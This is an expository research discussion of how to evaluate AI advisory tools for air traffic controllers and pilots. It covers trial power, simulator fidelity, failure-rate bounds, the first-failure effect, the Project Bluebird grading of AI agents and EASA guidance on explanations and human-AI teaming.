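The sample size of 64 comes from a rough calculation. In the 2024 uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the more transparent display raised students' sensitivity by 0.34. If controllers gained as much on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between individuals, the trial would need about 60 of them for 80 percent power. A sample of 64 therefore leaves little room for dropouts or for variation between conflicts, so researchers should simulate the whole trial before choosing a sample size.

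That is nearly twice as many controllers as took part in MAHALO, and recruiting them would probably require several countries to cooperate. With only 30 controllers, the same design could reliably detect a gain of about 0.47. This smaller trial would still be worth running if the researchers reported the confidence interval and shared their data so that it could be combined with data from later trials.

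## How far do simulator results hold in real operations?

If a simulator trial with 64 controllers, realistic errors and a preregistered analysis compared two displays, the result might well hold in a control room, because much of what a simulator leaves out affects both displays. The share of wrong advice that controllers catch is less likely to carry over, since it depends on how often they expect the advice to be wrong. No simulator trial of a practical size can show that serious failures are rare enough for routine use.

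### Physical, task and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator's equipment looks and behaves like real equipment. Task fidelity is how closely the work matches the real job, including the information operators have, the actions open to them and the time they have to act. Psychological fidelity is whether operators face the same mental demands and have the same motives as in real operations, including boredom and the fear of causing harm.

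A trial can be realistic in some ways and unrealistic in others. MAHALO's support tools resembled those of a working control centre, but software handled the routine traffic and the simulator stopped after every response. The kind of realism a trial needs depends on what it tests. Testing whether a heat map hides aircraft labels requires a realistic screen, and testing vigilance requires long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

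Researchers can partly measure how far simulator results hold. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, built a simulator of British airspace. Carvell and colleagues tested it by replaying instructions that trainees had given on NATS's training simulators and comparing the aircraft's paths. Across three exercises, the average error was 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. At least 92 percent of aircraft in each exercise stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of the original path. Instructors thought errors within these limits were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict, and the researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand. They left out aircraft that had received instructions their simulator did not yet use.

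That check says nothing about psychological fidelity, which is much harder to measure.

### What short trials leave out

In a typical trial, a controller deals with one conflict and clicks on an answer. In real operations, the controller has to radio the instruction, and the pilot has to read it back and carry it out. An aircraft flying at 480 knots travels 2.7 miles during a 20-second exchange. In the right-angle encounter between aircraft A and B, a 30-degree turn delayed by that long produces about 1 mile less separation. The pilot may also mishear the instruction, or refuse the heading because of a storm.

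Controllers in real operations also have to divide their attention among other tasks. In the first MUFASA trial, controllers accepted more advice when traffic was busy, so a trial with light duties may underestimate how often controllers accept advice without much checking.

A colleague could catch errors that one controller misses, but two controllers will often miss the same errors because they are looking at the same screen and the same persuasive explanation. Each may also assume that the other has checked. If each noticed 60 percent of wrong advisories independently, together they would miss only 16 percent, and missing the same errors would raise that figure.

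Rested volunteers in a simulator session of an hour or two are less tired than controllers at the end of a night shift. They also do not bear real responsibility, because accepting a bad advisory in a simulator harms nobody and leads to no investigation. Real responsibility might make controllers check advisories more carefully, or it might make them follow the system because that is easier to defend afterwards. Participants may also be unusually alert because they suspect that the researchers have planted an error. Simulator results could therefore overstate or understate how carefully controllers check advice in real operations.

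### No failures in 252 encounters

Suppose 14 controllers each handle 18 advisories, as in MAHALO's Swedish sample, and none of the 252 encounters ends in a loss of separation. The true failure rate, p, could still be well above zero. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁵², which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.2 percent. That value is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters.

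The encounters are not independent, because a careful controller will tend to be careful all 18 times. The bound rises quickly once the calculation allows for this:

| Correlation between one controller's outcomes | Equivalent number of independent encounters | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

Researchers cannot tell which row applies from a trial with no failures, because they need variation in the outcomes to estimate the correlation. They have to assume a value or take one from other data.

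The bound also covers all encounters, including those with sound advice. If only 13 of the 252 advisories were wrong, having no failures shows only that controllers fail on fewer than about 21 percent of wrong advisories, and even that assumes the 13 encounters are independent.

At a failure rate of 1.2 percent, a control centre that handled 1,000 advisories a day would have 12 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 independent advisories without a failure. If each controller handled 18 advisories, the researchers would need more than 16,000 controllers.

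A cheaper approach is to estimate separately how often the advisor gives dangerous advice and how often controllers follow it. Researchers could run the advisor on recorded traffic without any controllers and find, say, that it gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 encounters. A simulator trial with many such errors might then show that controllers follow 30 percent of them. Multiplying the two rates gives 3 failures in 100,000 encounters. The 30 percent is the less reliable figure, because controllers who see several errors an hour may catch a larger share of them than controllers who see one a year.

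### The first failure

People who have used a system for a long time without seeing it fail tend to handle its first failure worse than later ones. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. Operators may have stopped checking by then, and they do not yet know what a failure looks like, whereas afterwards they know that the system can fail and how.

Some loss of vigilance is reasonable when errors are rare. Take an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.81, for whom following wrong advice is ten times as bad as refusing right advice. Signal detection theory gives the best policy for different shares of wrong advice:

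| Share of advice that is wrong | Right advice the operator should follow | Wrong advice the operator should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | 94% |
| 5% | 90% | 71% |
| 1% | 99% | 36% |

This operator judges advice equally well in all three rows. When the advisor is very reliable, refusing every slightly doubtful advisory would reject too much good advice to justify the extra errors caught, so it is sensible to accept more of them. Operators could therefore catch 94 percent of errors in a trial where a quarter of the advice is wrong, but only about a third of errors in service.

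Real operators may do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that they examine every advisory equally closely. If they check the traffic less when errors are rare, their sensitivity falls as well. In Gegoff and colleagues' uncrewed-vehicle experiment, students with the more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice when the advisor was more reliable. Even the more reliable advisor was right only 90 percent of the time, far less often than an air traffic provider would want.

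Raising the share of wrong advice is still the only practical way to measure whether a display helps people judge the advice. To study responses to the first failure as well, researchers could begin with a long run of sound advice, then include one serious error before telling participants anything about the error rate. The main trial, with frequent errors, could follow on another day. Each participant can provide only one response to a first failure, so the estimate would be imprecise. If 16 of 64 controllers followed the bad advice, for example, the estimated rate would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 37 percent.

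### A cockpit assistant that overlooks something

A study of airline pilots comes closer to a working environment than most trials of AI advice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to land when a flight could not continue as planned. They sat at a desktop flight simulator with a sidestick, throttles and other cockpit controls, and used an AI assistant on a tablet.

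Each pilot used one of four versions. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second gave no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, even during normal flight. The third did both, and the fourth showed only a map and a table of airports.

The researchers built the assistant's weaknesses into the scenarios. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the assistant recommended Paris, a sound choice meant to establish trust. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and the assistant recommended Casablanca, although pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking into account that other flights bound for Hamburg would also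 divert there and could fill it.

This error is more realistic than a wrong sum, because the recommendation followed correctly from the information the assistant had. A display of its reasoning would not have revealed a problem with Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only the factors in the table, but the pilots still had to think of a missing factor themselves.

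Only two of the eight pilots with the recommendation-only version came up with their own options after the engine failure, but all eight did when Hamburg closed. Seven of the pilots without AI support also did in the Hamburg scenario, so the situation itself probably prompted the wider search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the assistant's limits, and that combining it with recommendations made decisions faster.

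Pilots with continuous support may have decided faster partly because the scenarios were short. The researchers started timing when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode. By then, pilots with continuous support had already been able to study the airports, and the emergency came only a few minutes into the scenario, while the information was still fresh. On a real flight, hours may pass without an emergency, and pilots may stop looking at the hints.

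The study also had pilots announce a decision without having to fly to the chosen airport. Each pilot decided alone, and only two of the 32 were captains. The assistant used a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of machine learning, so a learned model might fail in different situations.

### Grading AI agents as trainee controllers

Project Bluebird judges AI agents by the standard used for trainee air traffic controllers. NATS's new trainees take a five-month basic course and practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt the course for AI agents. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as they like, but their developers do not get the three exam exercises in advance.

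The framework leaves out two of the course's six areas of competence, communication and human factors. It also simplifies coordination by fixing in advance the levels at which aircraft should leave the sector. Instructors grade each area on a four-point scale and write a report on each run. An assessor then reads the reports and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

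Such grades are useful only if instructors broadly agree. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour scenarios, which included runs by human trainees and by AI agents. The average Spearman's rho between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings of the runs and 0 means unrelated ones. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. W adds little information here, because a value of 0.64 among seven instructors implies an average rho of about 0.58.

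Both figures were far above those from randomly shuffled scores, so the instructors shared a standard. But one instructor's grade is a rough measure, so a trial that used such grades would need several instructors to grade each run. Instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees, which makes it more reasonable to use the same scale for both.

The agents' own results come from three exam runs per agent in each round. The table shows whether the assessor found each area satisfactory:

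| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, improved after its developers revised it in response to the first reports. If the second round used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises.

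The safety grades show a weakness in the usual outcome measures. Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, so it would have scored perfectly in a trial that counted only those. The assessor marked it down because it repeatedly failed to ensure separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if they give no further ones. For example, they may stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another instead of expecting it to pass in time. The comments on Hawk list six failures of this kind and one unsafe instruction, none of which led to a loss of separation.

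The framework provides a professional standard and an AI-alone baseline, which many trials of advice lack. It does not test a controller working with advice, and the basic course is only the first stage of training. Researchers could extend it by recording the same exercises with controllers alone, an agent alone, and controllers advised by the agent, then asking instructors to grade the replays without knowing which setup produced each one.

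### Learning an advisor's weaknesses

Operators who use an advisor for months could learn when to ignore it, and a short trial would not show this. In think-aloud sessions with Hawk and Falcon, controllers lost confidence as they saw the same planning failure recur. Procter and colleagues argue that people's trust in a tool depends on how it was developed and tested, how they were trained, and their experience of working with it.

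Experiments rarely track how people learn from feedback when to use AI advice. Of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, ten had at least one condition in which participants were told whether answers had been right, and only three of those ten tracked how the use of advice changed from one decision to the next. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when the task gave them informative signals about whom to believe, but not otherwise. They also cite an experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task.

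Controllers get poor feedback on advice in real operations. If they refuse an advisory, they never see what would have happened, and if they accept it, they may never learn that a better solution existed. A provider could partly fix this by simulating refused advisories after a shift and showing controllers the results.

Controllers take a long time to discover an advisor's rare weaknesses, even with perfect feedback. Suppose an advisor fails in half of the encounters that involve a third, climbing aircraft, and these make up 2 percent of all encounters. It then fails once in 100 advisories on average. A controller who sees 18 advisories has a 17 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. After 300 advisories the chance is 95 percent, but the controller will have seen only three failures on average, which may not be enough to spot the pattern. Telling controllers about known weaknesses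 during training would be quicker and safer.

### When the model is updated

An update can make this knowledge wrong. Hawk often missed exit levels in January 2025, but in August all its aircraft reached them. Someone who still expected misses would have been needlessly suspicious.

An update can also make the controller and AI perform worse together, even when the AI itself becomes more accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 encounters involve only level traffic and 20 involve a climbing aircraft. The old advisor is wrong only in 10 of the 20 climbing cases. Controllers have learned this, so they follow it in level traffic and solve the climbing cases themselves, 19 of them safely. The pair therefore succeeds in 99 encounters. The new advisor makes only 5 errors, but all in level traffic. Controllers who keep their old habits follow those 5 errors and still solve the climbing cases themselves, so the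 pair's successes fall from 99 to 94, while the AI's own successes rise from 90 to 95.

Trial results for one version of an AI advisory tool apply to a later version only if the two behave similarly. A developer can check this without recruiting participants by running both versions on the same recorded traffic and listing the encounters in which their advice or explanations differ. If the new version only corrects a few old errors, a short briefing may be enough. If it makes errors in situations where controllers have learned to trust the old version, the provider needs a new trial with controllers who have used the old one, because newcomers won't have learned that trust.

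### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for AI. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, sets out detailed objectives for explanations and for human-AI teaming, but describes them as a first usable set that is not yet definitive guidance.

EASA divides AI systems into those that assist a person (Level 1), those that cooperate or collaborate with one (Level 2), and more autonomous systems (Level 3). An advisor whose proposals a controller can freely refuse seems to fit the upper part of Level 1, although EASA lists conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2. The explanation objectives matter at both levels, but EASA wrote most of the teaming objectives for the more collaborative Level 2 systems.

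EASA's objectives do not prescribe particular trials, but several of them correspond to things a trial could measure:

| EASA's objective for the developer | Evidence that a trial or test could supply |
|---|---|
| Explanations let users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Sensitivity to right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation |
| The detail and timing of explanations suit the task, the situation and the user | Performance in urgent and routine conflicts, with novices and experts |
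| Users can ask for more detail | How often they ask, especially when the advice is wrong |
| The explanation is valid | A comparison of the explanation with what actually determined the model's output |
| A collaborative system can recognise a user's suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one | Whether users accept better unfamiliar solutions and refuse worse ones |

The first row is consistent with the argument that explanations should be judged by whether they lead to informed decisions rather than acceptance. EASA also notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction should not be expected to raise trust. None of the objectives in the table sets a minimum number of operators, a share of wrong advice to include or an acceptable rate of overreliance, so developers and authorities have to settle these for each system.

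A display should not drop safety-critical details just because its user seems satisfied. EASA suggests in its guidance that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with low trust may want more. This plausibly describes what people ask for, but operators who trust an advisor too much are the least likely to request the information that would reveal an error.

EASA points out that European rules for air traffic management set no human-factors requirements for equipment design, unlike its certification rules for the flight decks of large aeroplanes. Providers must assess the safety of any change, including its human elements, but they need not carry out a full human-factors assessment. Until specific rules exist, EASA refers providers to existing guidance such as the Human Performance Assessment Process from Europe's air traffic modernisation programme.

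Newer proposals extend this framework. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, which adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning. Research on controller support already uses reinforcement learning. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes an en-route assistant with an added layer of explanations.

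In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic in them. It warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, that systems may be sensitive to model updates, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A provider that made a similar argument for an AI advisor, on the grounds that a controller checks every proposal, would need evidence that controllers catch wrong advice when it is as frequent as it would be in service.

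Some of that evidence can come only from operations. Under the 2024 objectives, developers should make it possible to record what the system received and produced and how it interacted with the user, in enough detail to detect deviations and follow trends. A centre with 1,000 advisories a day would record 300,000 in ten months, enough to detect failures that no simulator trial could. But the records alone would not show which advisories were wrong, so someone would have to review at least a sample of those that controllers accepted without incident.

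Conversational advisors, such as those built on language models, will make both trials and records harder to interpret. EASA notes that spoken natural language is flexible and doesn't require users to learn special commands, but it also increases the chance of misunderstanding and can add to workload. Two controllers who receive the same advisory may ask different questions and get different explanations. Researchers can still randomly assign people to work with or without such an advisor, but they can't assume that everyone who used it got the same explanation. They would need to record every exchange and check whether the answers were correct.
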